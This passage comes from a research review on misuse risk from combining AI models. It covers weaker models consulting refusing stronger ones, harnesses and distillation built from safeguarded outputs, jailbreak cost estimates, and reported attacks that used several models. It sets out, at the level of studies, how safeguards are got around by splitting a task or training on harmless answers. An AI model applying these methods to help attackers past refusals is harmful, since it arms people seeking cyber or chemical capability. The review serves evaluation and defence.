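| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 6 of 21 | 6 of 15 | 0 of 22 | 0 of 13 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 2 of 21 | 4 of 15 | 2 of 15 | 1 of 8 |

The totals differ because each pair of models has its own set of candidates. Gemma-4-31B recovered 78% with Opus's help and 57% with GPT-5.5's, but the GPT-5.5 set was larger and partly different, so these percentages don't show that Opus is a better consultant.

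The gains are smaller as a share of the whole benchmark. On BountyBench, Gemma-4-31B solved 14 of 43 tasks without a consultant. With GPT-5.5 as consultant, it recovered 3 of 9 candidate tasks, which raised its total to at least 17 (40%), a gain of at least 7 percentage points. GPT-5.5 solved 23 tasks (53%) in the raw condition.

The true total could be higher than 17, because the researchers tried consultation only on the candidates, not on the 20 tasks that GPT-5.5 had failed. The experiment therefore can't show whether the pair could solve a task that neither model can solve alone.

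The results with Opus show that the consultant does not have to be the better model overall. In the raw condition, Opus solved 14 BountyBench tasks, the same number as Gemma in its harness. Gemma then solved two more with Opus's help, for a total of at least 16. The pair solved more than either model alone, probably because the two had solved partly different tasks. But the providers' safeguards stayed on in the raw condition and may have lowered the scores of both Opus and GPT-5.5.

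A more basic limit is that these figures don't measure what attackers gain from current products. The stronger model completed every candidate task when the researchers asked it directly, with its provider's safeguards in place. The refusals came from instructions the researchers added. For these tasks, an attacker could have skipped the weaker model and asked GPT-5.5 or Opus to do the whole job. The experiment tests whether a strict refusal policy still protects an ability once an orchestrator divides the task.

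The study reports no rerun of the failed tasks without a consultant, so the retry error could inflate all of its hacking results. For chance alone to explain Gemma-4-31B's 8 successes out of 14, the model would need about a 25% chance of success per attempt on every candidate, which is unlikely for such a varied set of tasks. But if only four or five candidates had that chance, they would account for two or three of the eight successes.

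The experiment also did not test a copy of the weaker model as the consultant. The consultant could take up to 16 steps with its own tools and up to ten minutes on each question, so some of the gain may come from extra work on a well-defined question, which a copy could also do. In the hacking test by Jones and colleagues, Mixtral gained nothing from answering its own questions, but that setup was much simpler and had no tools.

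### The orchestrator's skill as the limit

Changing the orchestrator made much more difference than changing the consultant. Muse-Glimmer-30B recovered the same six CyBench tasks with either consultant, but the two Gemma models had very different results with the same consultant, GPT-5.5. The larger Gemma model recovered eight of its 14 candidate tasks. All 14 were also candidates for the smaller model, which recovered none of them. The smaller model's two successes were on easier tasks that the larger one had already solved alone.

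A simple calculation shows why the orchestrator matters so much. Suppose that a task has three missing pieces. For each piece, the consultant gives a correct answer with probability c, and the orchestrator asks the right question and uses the answer properly with probability u. If these chances are independent, the assisted attempt succeeds with probability

(c × u)³.

With a consultant whose c is 90%, an orchestrator with u at 90% succeeds 53% of the time, and one with u at 50% succeeds 9% of the time. A perfect consultant would raise these figures to 73% and 12.5%, gains of about 20 and 3 points. A stronger consultant therefore helps little when the orchestrator often fails to use its answers.

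An orchestrator's score when working alone is a poor guide to how well it can direct a stronger model that refuses. Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-27B each solved 14 BountyBench tasks alone. With GPT-5.5, Gemma recovered 3 of its 9 candidate tasks and Qwen recovered none of its 9, although the two sets had eight tasks in common.

A score counts the tasks a model completes but doesn't show why it fails the others. If a model fails because it lacks a fact, a consultant can supply it, but an answer won't help a model that has the facts and loses track of what it has already tried. Using help also requires skills that matter less when a model works alone, such as recognising what is missing. The researchers suggest that the two models differed in how well they divided the task, kept track of progress, checked answers and built on them.

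The clearest example compares Gemma-4-31B with Muse-Glimmer-30B on one BountyBench task. Gemma itself examined the software and asked the consultant for help three times. It tested each answer, used the result in its next step, and succeeded with both consultants.

Muse failed all six of its attempts, although it queried Opus 18, 21 and 27 times in three of them. It repeatedly queried Opus about files that only Muse could open and about facts it already had. Opus refused 19 of the 66 queries in those three attempts, so refusals were not the main obstacle.

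This shows how consultation can fail, but it doesn't explain Qwen's result. Muse was also much weaker than Gemma without help, solving only one of the 23 BountyBench tasks that GPT-5.5 solved.

The difference between Gemma and Qwen also comes from only three tasks. If the two were equally good at using help, and each of three tasks was solved by just one of them, the same model would solve all three a quarter of the time. Gemma also recovered a larger share than Qwen on CyBench, which makes a real difference more likely.

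A training experiment gives more direct evidence that the skill matters. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) used 50 multiple-choice biology questions that well-protected models refuse and weak ones get wrong. The orchestrator, Qwen2.5-7B, does about as well as random guessing on them.

Brown and colleagues then trained Qwen to divide tasks better. It still lacked the knowledge to answer the questions itself, but its scores rose with six of the seven stronger models it consulted. With OpenAI's o3, for example, its score rose from 52.0% to 68.8%. An attacker may therefore be able to get more uplift without using a more capable model in either role.

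None of these results shows what consultation would add to the best willing model available. Brown and colleagues kept only questions that three strong, willing models answered the same way. Anyone can download two of those models, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3. An attacker with either could have obtained the expected answers without a consultant, so the uplift over Qwen2.5-7B is a poor measure of marginal risk.

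The Microsoft team also used orchestrators that are small compared with the largest open-weight models. The team expects larger orchestrators to plan better and perhaps gain more from consulting another model. But they would also solve more tasks alone, leaving fewer for a consultant to help with. An experiment with GLM-5.3 as the orchestrator would show which effect is larger.

### Scores on biology plans

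*Divide, Consult, Conquer* also measures written answers to harmful biology requests. Gemma-4-31B was the orchestrator, and GPT-5.5 or Grok-4.3 was the consultant. Grok-4.3 scored the answers from 0 to 100 using rubrics that an expert wrote. The researchers couldn't construct candidates as they had for hacking, because providers' safeguards often blocked direct requests and a written answer doesn't simply pass or fail.

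Across all requests, Gemma averaged 62.3 alone, 75.3 in the harness without a consultant, and 83.1 with either consultant. The harness therefore accounted for 13.0 of the 20.8 points gained, and consultation for the other 7.8.

The harness gave Gemma information about the rubric, so some of the harness's 13.0 points may come from knowing what the judge would reward rather than from greater ability. This doesn't affect the 7.8 points, since Gemma had the same information with and without a consultant.

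However, each assisted answer required at least ten successful consultations, so it took much more work. Using a copy of Gemma as the consultant would show how much of the 7.8 points came from the stronger models' knowledge. Grok-4.3 also judged answers it had helped produce, but favouritism probably had little effect, because answers produced with GPT-5.5's help had the same average score.

These scores can't show how much of the stronger models' ability Gemma obtained. When the researchers asked GPT-5.5 directly, it scored close to zero because its safeguards blocked the requests, so nobody knows what it could have scored without them. The scores also don't show whether any of the plans would work.

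### Defeating the refusals instead

An attacker who can easily defeat a stronger model's refusals might not need a weaker one. The stronger model can then do the whole task itself, which avoids errors the weaker model could make in using its answers. Jones and colleagues made only weak attempts to defeat refusals in their experiments, and they acknowledge that better jailbreaks might beat combinations of models on some of their tasks.

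Their reply is that every attacker has limited skill. For an attacker who can't get past the refusals, combining the models achieves something that neither would do alone. It would still work if jailbreaks became very difficult or impossible, because it doesn't require the stronger model to break any rule. This is convincing as an argument about future models. Whether combinations matter now depends on how hard it is to get past current models' refusals.

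Brown and colleagues compared the two approaches, allowing each method up to twelve calls to the stronger model per question. The table shows the share of the 50 biology questions answered correctly. The jailbreak results are for the best of four methods on each model.

| Stronger model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Consulted by Qwen | Consulted by Qwen after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
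| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 45.3% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 41.6% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 52.8% | 65.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 52.0% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 79.3% | 82.0% |

GPT-5 resisted jailbreaks best, and consultation worked far better against it than jailbreaks did. Against Claude and Gemini, jailbreaks worked as well as consultation or slightly better. These results support the reply by Jones and colleagues for well-protected models and the objection for the others.

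Refusals still limited consultation. GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of the separate questions, compared with about 1% of the original questions when asked directly. The consultation scores also include some lucky guesses, because the questions were multiple-choice, while a refusal always counted as wrong. Random guessing would have scored higher than GPT-5's 1.3%.

The cost of a jailbreak varies widely between models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would spend to find a reusable jailbreak, one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field. In July 2026, the estimate was less than $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one with the same tools would cost more than $14,000. A skilled attacker might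 pay less, and a well-funded group could afford the higher figure.

Protection can also improve quickly. AISI found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart.

The objection is strong for now, because an attacker who can jailbreak a capable model for $300 has little reason to build a harness around a weaker one. Consultation becomes more attractive when only the best-protected models have the ability the attacker needs. Better refusals will push attackers towards it, unless open-weight models can already do the whole task.

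## Help a stronger model prepares in advance

A stronger model can also help before the attack, either by writing software for a weaker model to run in or by producing answers that someone then uses to train the weaker model. Both kinds of help keep working after access to the stronger model ends. A consultant, in contrast, has to be available during the attack, and the orchestrator loses its help if the provider closes the account.

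### Software written for a weaker model

*AI4AI at Test-Time* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a stronger model can achieve just by writing a harness. A "builder" model wrote the harness, and a weaker "target" model then answered questions in it. The builder could include instructions, checks or code that answered questions directly. The target's weights did not change.

The 3,900 questions came from four tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want. Each builder received a random 5% sample, 195 questions with their answers, and used it to test and revise its harness. Builders typically tested their harnesses five times. The researchers then ran the finished harness on the full set without further help from the builder.

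Of the 72 runs, 57 used GPT-5.4-mini as the target and 15 used Gemini 3.5 Flash. GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.49 out of 1 without a harness. With one, it averaged 0.76 over its 57 runs and reached 0.91 in the best run, and all of them beat its unaided score.

| Author of the harness for GPT-5.4-mini | Average score |
|---|---|
| No harness | 0.488 |
| GPT-5.4-mini itself | 0.681 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, lowest reasoning effort | 0.711 |
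| Claude Opus 4.7, highest reasoning effort | 0.856 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.875 |
| Human researchers | 0.939 |

GPT-5.4-mini gained 0.39 from the harnesses GPT-5.5 wrote and 0.19 from those it wrote for itself, so about half of the improvement did not require a stronger model. The harness human researchers wrote did better than both. A model that builds harnesses therefore adds little where people have already published a good one, but it can produce one for a new task without an expert.

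With the same five builders, the stronger target, Gemini 3.5 Flash, gained 0.11 (from 0.76 to 0.87), while GPT-5.4-mini gained 0.26. One test, BigToM, accounted for 96% of Gemini's gain. Every builder lowered Gemini's score on at least one of the four tests, so prepared help can hurt the performance of a model that already does a task well.

### A better model or a stored solution

Much of the improvement came from code that answered questions without calling GPT-5.4-mini. In the 18 runs where Qian and colleagues could trace how the harness had produced each answer, code answered between 10% and nearly 100% of the questions. Runs where code answered a larger share tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.72).

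At the top of that range, Claude Opus 4.7 had stored its own solution in a program, which answered almost every question and scored 0.88. GPT-5.4-mini contributed almost nothing, so calling this uplift of GPT-5.4-mini would be misleading.

Other harnesses helped the model itself, for example by narrowing what it had to work out. One built by Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.87 even though code answered only 46% of the questions. Runs that included code able to solve questions averaged 0.775, only slightly above the 0.750 average for runs without it. The correlation may therefore arise partly because better builders wrote both more code and better code.

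An evaluator could separate the two effects by running the harness with the weaker model disconnected. Whatever still succeeds is a stored solution.

The stronger model's developer has reason to care which part of the system did the work, even if an attacker does not. A stored solution to a dangerous task, such as a finished attack program, is harmful in itself, so refusals and classifiers have a chance to stop the stronger model from writing it. A harness that only edits files more reliably or interrupts repeated commands looks like ordinary software. Working safeguards should therefore block many stored solutions but very few general harnesses.

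BigToM, a theory-of-mind test, favours stored solutions because its questions follow templates and their wording often reveals whether a character saw an event. Code answered about 94% of these questions on average, compared with 36% on a test based on free-form dialogue. Qian and colleagues argue that using such patterns isn't cheating, because finding them is part of a builder's ability. This is a fair defence of the study as a test of builders, but a real attack has no question templates to exploit.

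The results should carry over best to dangerous work that repeats the same steps many times and has a clear test of success. They are a poor guide to work in which each case is different. Even the strongest harnesses became less accurate as questions grew more complex. On questions about characters' beliefs, their accuracy fell from 99.9% with no nested beliefs to 70% with four levels of nesting (what one character thinks another believes, and so on).

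### Evidence from software security

An experiment with defensive security agents comes closer to a dangerous task. In *Reinforcement Building* (Lbath, Delaitre and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 built harnesses for open-weight models that repair software vulnerabilities. Opus read records of the weaker model's attempts, diagnosed recurring failures and proposed changes to the weaker model's instructions and tools. The system kept a change only if it raised the success rate on separate tasks. The table shows the share of 200 new vulnerabilities that each model repaired.

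| Weaker model | Basic harness | Harness built by Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 4.8% | 40.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 45.5% | 77.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 59.5% | 91.8% |

For Gemma-4-31B, Opus's work took 85 minutes and cost about $22, not counting the weaker model's own runs.

The harnesses mostly corrected unproductive behavior. With the basic harness, Gemma-4-31B often repeated a command until it ran out of steps, and 45% of its attempts ended before it submitted a repair. The new harness interrupted the repetition and reduced that share to 0.5%. Gemma-4-E4B tended to stop before it had a working repair, so its harness prompted it to continue until an automatic check passed.

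Lbath and colleagues argue that Opus did more than store knowledge in the harness. Opus never saw the test tasks, and a filter removed details of particular repairs. In shorter builds where Opus could not read the official fixes for the training vulnerabilities, Gemma-4-E4B still improved from 4.0% to 20.2%. The argument is convincing. It makes this result more relevant to safety than the theory-of-mind scores, because the gain came from general tools and procedures that a safeguarded model would have little reason to refuse to write.

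Repairing a vulnerability is different from exploiting one. Each task included an input that triggered the flaw and an automatic test of the repair, and an intruder in an unfamiliar network would usually have neither. Lbath and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could also use the method, but they tested it only on repairs.

The builder has to be better than the target. Gemma-4-31B gained only 6.5 points from a harness it built for itself, but 26.7 points from one built by Muse-Glimmer-30B, another open-weight model of about the same size. Using the basic harness, Muse repaired 87.5% of the vulnerabilities, more than Gemma did with Opus's help, so anyone who has Muse gains little by improving Gemma. Opus's advantage over Muse as a builder was much larger for GPT-OSS-120B than for Gemma. GPT-OSS-120B gained 32.2 points from Opus's harness and 3.8 from Muse's.

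### Prepared help that doesn't fit

Instructions that help a strong model can make a weak one perform worse. *Skill Transfer* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested "skills", which are packages of instructions, scripts and reference material that an agent loads when it needs them. The skills helped the stronger models, but in six of eight comparisons a weaker model did worse with a skill than without one. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, solved 48% of spreadsheet tasks without a skill and 39.5% with one.

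Lan and colleagues attribute this to steps that a strong model takes without being told and a weak one leaves out. A stronger model then compared the two models' attempts and added the missing steps to the skill. In all eight comparisons, the weaker models did better with the adapted skills than with no skill. Lan and colleagues conclude that adaptation can usually supply missing steps but rarely makes up for a lack of ability.

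The strongest model does not always write the most useful skills for other models. *SkillGen* (2026) reports 120 comparisons in which a model used a skill that another model had written. The skill did no harm in 70% of them and raised the score by more than 5 points in 42%. Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model, wrote the best skills for one set of simulated household tasks. *WikiSkill* (2026) reports that skills from a model with 4 billion parameters raised Gemini 3.5 Flash's mathematics score from 33.0% to 67.5%, although some of the small model's other workarounds held stronger models back. An open-weight model that does not refuse may therefore be able to prepare some of the help that an evaluator would expect only from a frontier model.

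The effect of a harness also varies from model to model. In the tests by Lbath and colleagues, the harness built for Muse raised Gemma-4-31B's success rate by 24.5 points but lowered GPT-OSS-120B's by 12.2. An attacker who switches to a new model may have to prepare the harness again.

### Training examples from a stronger model

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. Developers routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. It changes the weaker model itself, unlike a harness.

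In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on harmless outputs can give a model a dangerous ability. They trained open-weight models, modified not to refuse, on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to harmless chemistry questions. The models then wrote instructions for eight chemical-weapons tasks. The "gap recovered" metric measures how far the training moved each model towards Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score without its refusals.

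The researchers scored the instructions in two ways. A keyword rubric counted technical terms that often appeared in answers by a helpful-only Claude model. In an "anchored comparison", another model graded each part of an answer against reference answers, checking for accurate details and coherent steps.

On the anchored comparison, the gap recovered ranged from 24.7% for Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest of four models, to 38.8% for Llama 3.3 70B. On the keyword rubric, it was 34.2% for Gemma 2 27B and 61.5% for Llama 3.3 70B. Larger models seem to recover a larger share of the gap, but four models are too few to separate the effect of size from other differences. A larger share may not mean a larger improvement in points, because a larger model probably starts with a smaller gap to Claude.

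The two methods give very different results for the same model, so it matters which is more accurate.

| Test of the scoring method | Keyword rubric | Anchored comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with experts on which answer was better | 75% | 88% |
| Lowered the score for a deliberate mistake | 10.5% | 50.9% |

Always choosing the longer answer would have agreed with the experts 72% of the time, so the rubric was barely better than judging by length. It also rated expert-vetted procedures for harmless chemicals no higher than untrained Llama's answers. Because the keywords came from a Claude model, training on Claude's answers could raise the rubric score just by teaching Claude's vocabulary. The 38.8% figure is therefore more credible than the 61.5%.

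Even the anchored comparison missed about half of the deliberate mistakes, and a single mistake can ruin a chemical procedure. Nobody carried out the instructions, so the chance that someone could make a weapon from them may have risen much less than the scores did.

The study has the controls needed to attribute the gain to the stronger model. Kaunismaa and colleagues repeated the training with the weaker models' own answers and, separately, with chemistry textbooks. On the anchored comparison, neither helped much, and some results were negative. Claude's answers on less closely related subjects also produced smaller gains, which suggests the models learned some chemistry and were not just copying a style.

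Answers from a newer model helped more. Llama 3.3 70B recovered 71.1% of the gap after training on answers from Claude 4 Opus, but this is still the gap between Llama and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, not between Llama and Opus. For example, if Llama scored 10 before this training, Sonnet 20 and Opus 30, recovering 71% of the gap to Sonnet would bring Llama to 17.1, which is only 36% of the way to Opus.

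The result is still worrying, because an open-weight model unchanged since its release can become more dangerous whenever a better closed model appears. Safeguards offset only part of this increase. Training on harmful answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet recovered 50.9% of the gap, while training on a matching set of harmless answers recovered 33.7%. Blocking the harmful answers therefore reduced the gain by about a third, but the newer model's harmless answers more than made up for that reduction.

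No comparable experiment measures how much hacking ability one model passes to another in this way, but companies may already be transferring it on a large scale. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports that Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, distilled the hacking abilities of leading American models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), by the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, also lists Z.ai among the companies that have distilled American models. If Anthropic is right, some of the skill that evaluators measured in Z.ai's open-weight models came from closed models.

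### Live and prepared help compared

| | Live help | Prepared software | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the stronger model | Rises with every task | Mostly a single payment | Mostly a single payment, plus the cost of training |
| Reuse | Little, since each task raises new questions | Similar tasks, often only with the same weaker model | Any related task, by anyone with the trained weights |
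| Access to the stronger model | Necessary throughout | Necessary only during preparation | Necessary only during preparation |
| Unforeseen problems | The stronger model can respond | The weaker model has to cope, with whatever tools the builder supplied | The weaker model has to cope, with whatever it learned |
| What a provider could notice | Questions during the attack | A programming session before the attack | Many similar requests before the attack |

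Prepared help pays off when there are many similar tasks. If preparation costs F and live help costs c per task, preparation is cheaper once the number of tasks exceeds

F / c.

If live help costs, say, 50 cents per task, a $22 harness breaks even after 44 tasks. The true number would be higher, because building the harness also requires many runs of the weaker model.

A provider can interrupt live help by banning the account, and any new safeguard applies to that help immediately. Neither measure affects software or weights that an attacker already has, so the provider can intervene only during preparation, possibly months before an attack.

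But a stronger model that helps only in advance can't respond to events during the attack. When a user revealed a task's requirements one at a time, a stronger model helped much less at the start than at the end. A model that helps in advance has even less information, because it is never given the specific task. Prepared help should therefore suit routine attacks on similar targets better than a long intrusion into one unfamiliar network.

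Providers can detect this preparation more easily when it happens on a large scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns by three Chinese companies that generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A single request could look harmless, but the campaigns were recognizable by their volume, repetitive structure and coordination between accounts. Anthropic detected one campaign before the company behind it had released the model it was training.

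Most of the training runs by Kaunismaa and colleagues used about 5,000 answers, less than a three-thousandth of that volume. Monitoring for large, repetitive campaigns is therefore better suited to catching a company that copies many abilities than a small group that wants only one. In October 2026, Anthropic said early evidence suggested that its new defences had left distillers with 90% to 99% less data. Even a 99% cut to 16 million exchanges would leave 160,000. The NSA, CISA and FBI add that companies spread requests across several providers, so each provider may see only part of a campaign.

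Harness building involves far less traffic. Opus needed only 13 sessions to build the harness for Gemma-4-31B, so a provider would have to examine the sessions' content. That content may hold more evidence than a consultant's separate questions do, because the builder needs examples of the task or records of failed attempts to fit a harness to a weaker model. For a dangerous task, those could reveal what the software is for.

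## Whether testing models one at a time is enough

Jones and colleagues' experiments support a general objection to testing models one at a time:

1. A dangerous-capability evaluation should give an upper bound on what someone could do with a model.
2. People who misuse the model will have other models and harnesses too.
3. A combination can complete more than any of its members will complete alone.
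4. So a test of one model doesn't give the upper bound.

The experiments directly support only the claim about combinations. The rest depends on what evaluations are for and on what attackers actually do.

### The upper bound an evaluation should give

A model that completes a task in a test can do at least that much. But a developer deciding whether to release it needs to know what people can't do with it, and failed tests are weaker evidence of that. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that no test can establish a strict upper bound on a model's abilities, because a better harness or more training might bring out abilities the evaluator missed. In one benchmark it cites, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a class of software vulnerabilities. With a new harness, the same model exploited 71% in a single attempt and all of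 them in several. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) also concludes that current tests can't rule out a harmful capability.

For misuse, Barnett and Thiergart accept a more practical bound. A test can show that a model adds no risk if the evaluators are better than any attacker at getting dangerous work out of it. Evaluators might manage this with something attackers lack, such as a helpful-only version of the model. They lose that advantage once the weights are public or stolen.

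An evaluator who tests only the released version of one model can easily underestimate what an attacker could do with two. Yet evaluation frameworks still tend to define the risk in terms of a single model. *FUSE* (2026), for example, defines a model's dangerous capability as its ability to advance an attacker along a path to misuse. That definition could cover a model that helps with only part of the attacker's plan, but only if the test includes the rest of the plan.

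### Attackers who used several models

AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes the clearest real case of attackers dividing work between models. A Russian-speaking individual or small group, apparently motivated by money, used models from at least two commercial providers to break into more than 600 network security devices in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. One model wrote most of their tools, planned attacks and assisted with daily operations. The attackers consulted another when they needed help getting further into a particular network.

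AWS doesn't name the models, but CyberInsider's *Hacker used AI to breach 600 FortiGate appliances across 55 countries* and Cyber Security News both identify them as DeepSeek and Claude. Cyber Security News reports that DeepSeek wrote the attack plans and Claude carried out vulnerability assessments. This differs slightly from the division AWS describes, so the exact roles remain uncertain.

The attackers stole complete credential databases from some organisations, but they mostly failed when a target required more than the simplest methods. When conditions differed from the models' plans, they couldn't adapt and moved on to easier targets. AWS concludes that AI increased their efficiency and scale but didn't deepen their skill. Nobody knows whether a single model would have helped them as much.

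A larger theft involved Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1* reports findings by the company Gambit Security that one hacker breached nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026 and took hundreds of millions of records. The hacker's 1,088 prompts led to 5,317 commands, and Claude Code ran about 75% of the commands sent to government computers. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal* attributes the breach to a small group.

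GPT-4.1's contribution is less clear. *Hacker Used Anthropic's Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that its tools had refused the hacker's attempts to violate its policies and that it had banned the accounts. Both versions of events could be true if GPT-4.1 refused some requests and answered others that looked harmless, but neither company's statement establishes this.

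OpenAI has noticed the pattern in other cases. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that attackers increasingly appear to use several models, and gives three examples:

- A probably Russian influence operation had ChatGPT write prompts that seemed intended for other video-generating models.
- Chinese-language accounts that used ChatGPT for phishing and malware also asked it about further automation with DeepSeek. OpenAI couldn't confirm that they went ahead.
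- An influence operation that Anthropic exposed in 2025 was linked to an actor that OpenAI had disrupted the year before.

Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) describes the attackers in these cases as typically planning with ChatGPT and then carrying out the plans with other models. This overstates the evidence. The video prompts fit the description, although OpenAI had to infer the other model from the prompts. The DeepSeek plan may never have gone beyond research, and the last example shows only that an actor used different providers.

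Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a French-speaking hacktivist who targeted European political parties, media and think tanks in spring 2026. The hacktivist's agents did reconnaissance, reviewed code and vetted findings from different AI models. The hacktivist got inside at least 14 of 42 targets. Anthropic doesn't name the other models or estimate how much the vetting helped.

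The hacktivist used stolen API keys, the credentials that let software use a provider's models. In another of Anthropic's cases, a Russian-speaking criminal broke into an AI company's testing system and took keys for several providers. A single theft may therefore give an attacker access to several models without opening an account with any provider.

### Cases that only resemble cooperation

An attacker can divide work among several sessions or copies of one model, but this adds no ability that the model lacks. An attacker can also replace a model that refuses with one that doesn't, and then only the replacement's abilities matter. Threat reports often describe these practices together with cases where attackers combine the abilities of different models.

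Several of the cases below come from *Keep going bro, you've got this*, in which Talos, Cisco's security research group, analysed logs that attackers' AI tools left behind. Others come from Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, and from *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek* (2026), by the company Hunt.io.

| Attacker and source | Models | What the attacker did | Result |
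|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-speaking espionage group (Anthropic) | Claude | Had a lead agent delegate work to many subagents | Targeted about 50 organisations and breached several |
| Users of the Hephaestus toolkit (Talos) | Not named | Divided attacks among more than a dozen specialised agents | Breached a series of targets, mostly in Southeast Asia |
| Russian-speaking malware developer (OpenAI) | ChatGPT | Requested separate pieces of code through several accounts | Probably assembled them into malware elsewhere |
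| Spanish-speaking hacker (Talos) | One model that refused and one without refusals | Replaced the model that refused | Stole at least one app's database, with over 1,300 users |
| Chinese-speaking hacker (Unit 42) | DeepSeek, with several others set up | Used DeepSeek for automated attacks and barely used most of the others | Failed with the automated attacks but succeeded with manual ones |
| Suspected Chinese operators (Hunt.io) | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Ran it in Claude Code | Compromised government systems in Afghanistan and Thailand |

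The last case was probably one company's model running in another company's harness. Hunt.io calls it a "two-model split", with DeepSeek reasoning and Claude Code running commands and tracking sessions, but Claude Code is a harness, and the evidence Hunt.io describes doesn't show that a Claude model took part. The case still supports the objection to single-model tests, because a developer who tests a model only in the developer's own harness could underestimate what attackers can do with it.

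The case from Unit 42 shows why a list of installed models is poor evidence that the models cooperated. The hacker had set up Qwen, GLM, Kimi and MiniMax models, but DeepSeek did the reasoning in the recorded attacks. The hacker used Claude Code only to test connections. OpenAI's Codex may have helped with exploits, but no conversation logs survived. OpenAI confirmed that its safeguards had refused requests and that it had disabled an account it believes belonged to the hacker.

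Attackers' plans to make AI systems cooperate can also fail. Talos found a Turkish-speaking attacker who wanted one AI system to direct others on several servers, but found no sign that the arrangement ever worked. Google reports the first malware it had observed querying a language model for commands during live operations, but that malware used only one model.

These reports show that attackers have access to several models and switch between them when convenient. They provide much weaker evidence that combining models helps attackers accomplish more, since no report compares an attack with what the same people could have done using one model.

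The reports probably also miss some combinations. In a 2025 report quoted by the security blog mbgsec (2025), Anthropic acknowledged that it can see only how people use Claude. A provider whose model acts as a consultant would see a series of separate questions and might never learn about the orchestrator. The most detailed evidence came from attackers who left their files on publicly accessible servers, as in the cases from AWS, Hunt.io and Unit 42. More careful attackers may combine models more skilfully without anyone finding out.

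### The case for testing only the strongest model

A developer could accept that attackers combine models and still see no need to test combinations. Suppose it uses a good harness to test the helpful-only version of the strongest available model. If that model is at least as good as any possible partner at every step, the ceiling argument about designers and implementers applies. The helpful-only score is then an upper bound for every pair that includes a weaker model, regardless of which model designs and which implements.

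The helpful-only approach is also practical because it needs only one thorough test, whereas twenty models form 190 pairs, each of which could work together in several ways. It also accounts for the possibility that an attacker gets past the refusals.

This reply substantially weakens the best-known evidence for testing combinations. On the flawed-code tasks, Claude 3 Opus scored 0% alone because it refused, and a helpful-only version might well have scored more than the 43% that Opus and Llama 2 70B reached together. The experiment shows that testing the refusing model does not give an upper bound on what the combination can do, though testing the helpful-only model might have.

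The reply is strongest when the helpful-only model fails. If the strongest model can't complete a dangerous task even without refusals, adding a weaker partner with no special strengths shouldn't change that. The evaluator still has to find the model's best performance, which Barnett and Thiergart describe as difficult in practice. The harness raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 5% to 71% without a second model, so any upper bound based on the lower score would have been wrong.

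### Partners with special abilities

The ceiling argument holds only if the strongest model is at least as good as the others at every step, not just better overall. Suppose an attack requires finding a vulnerability and then writing an exploit for it. Model A finds a usable vulnerability 50% of the time and exploits it 80% of the time, so it completes 40% of attacks. Model B finds one 70% of the time but exploits it only 20% of the time, so it completes 14%. If B finds the vulnerability and A exploits it, they complete 0.7 × 0.8 = 56%. This is more than the 40% A completes alone, and more than the 48% an attacker would get by having each model attempt the whole attack separately, assuming their successes are independent.

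The abilities to discover vulnerabilities and to write exploits for them don't necessarily improve together. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing, and put Claude Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead. It found no such clear advance in discovering vulnerabilities. Companies with access to Mythos Preview reported many more vulnerabilities than before, but they were also spending much more on the search.

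Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in curl, a widely used and heavily checked program whose maintainers had already used other AI tools. Its four other reports were false alarms. The security company AISLE claims that small open models can recognise several of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. However, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overstated?* notes that those models received a lot of help, including being told which parts of the code to examine and what kind of flaw to look for.

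None of this evidence shows a weaker model finding vulnerabilities better than Mythos Preview. If a cheap model is only as good, an attacker can search more code for the same money, but the pair has no ability that Mythos Preview lacks. The best evidence of complementary strengths still comes from ordinary programming, where Li and colleagues paired five stronger models with GPT-5.6 Luna and four of them did better than they had alone. Special abilities are therefore a gap in the ceiling argument, but nobody has shown how large it is for dangerous tasks.

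### Stronger models released later

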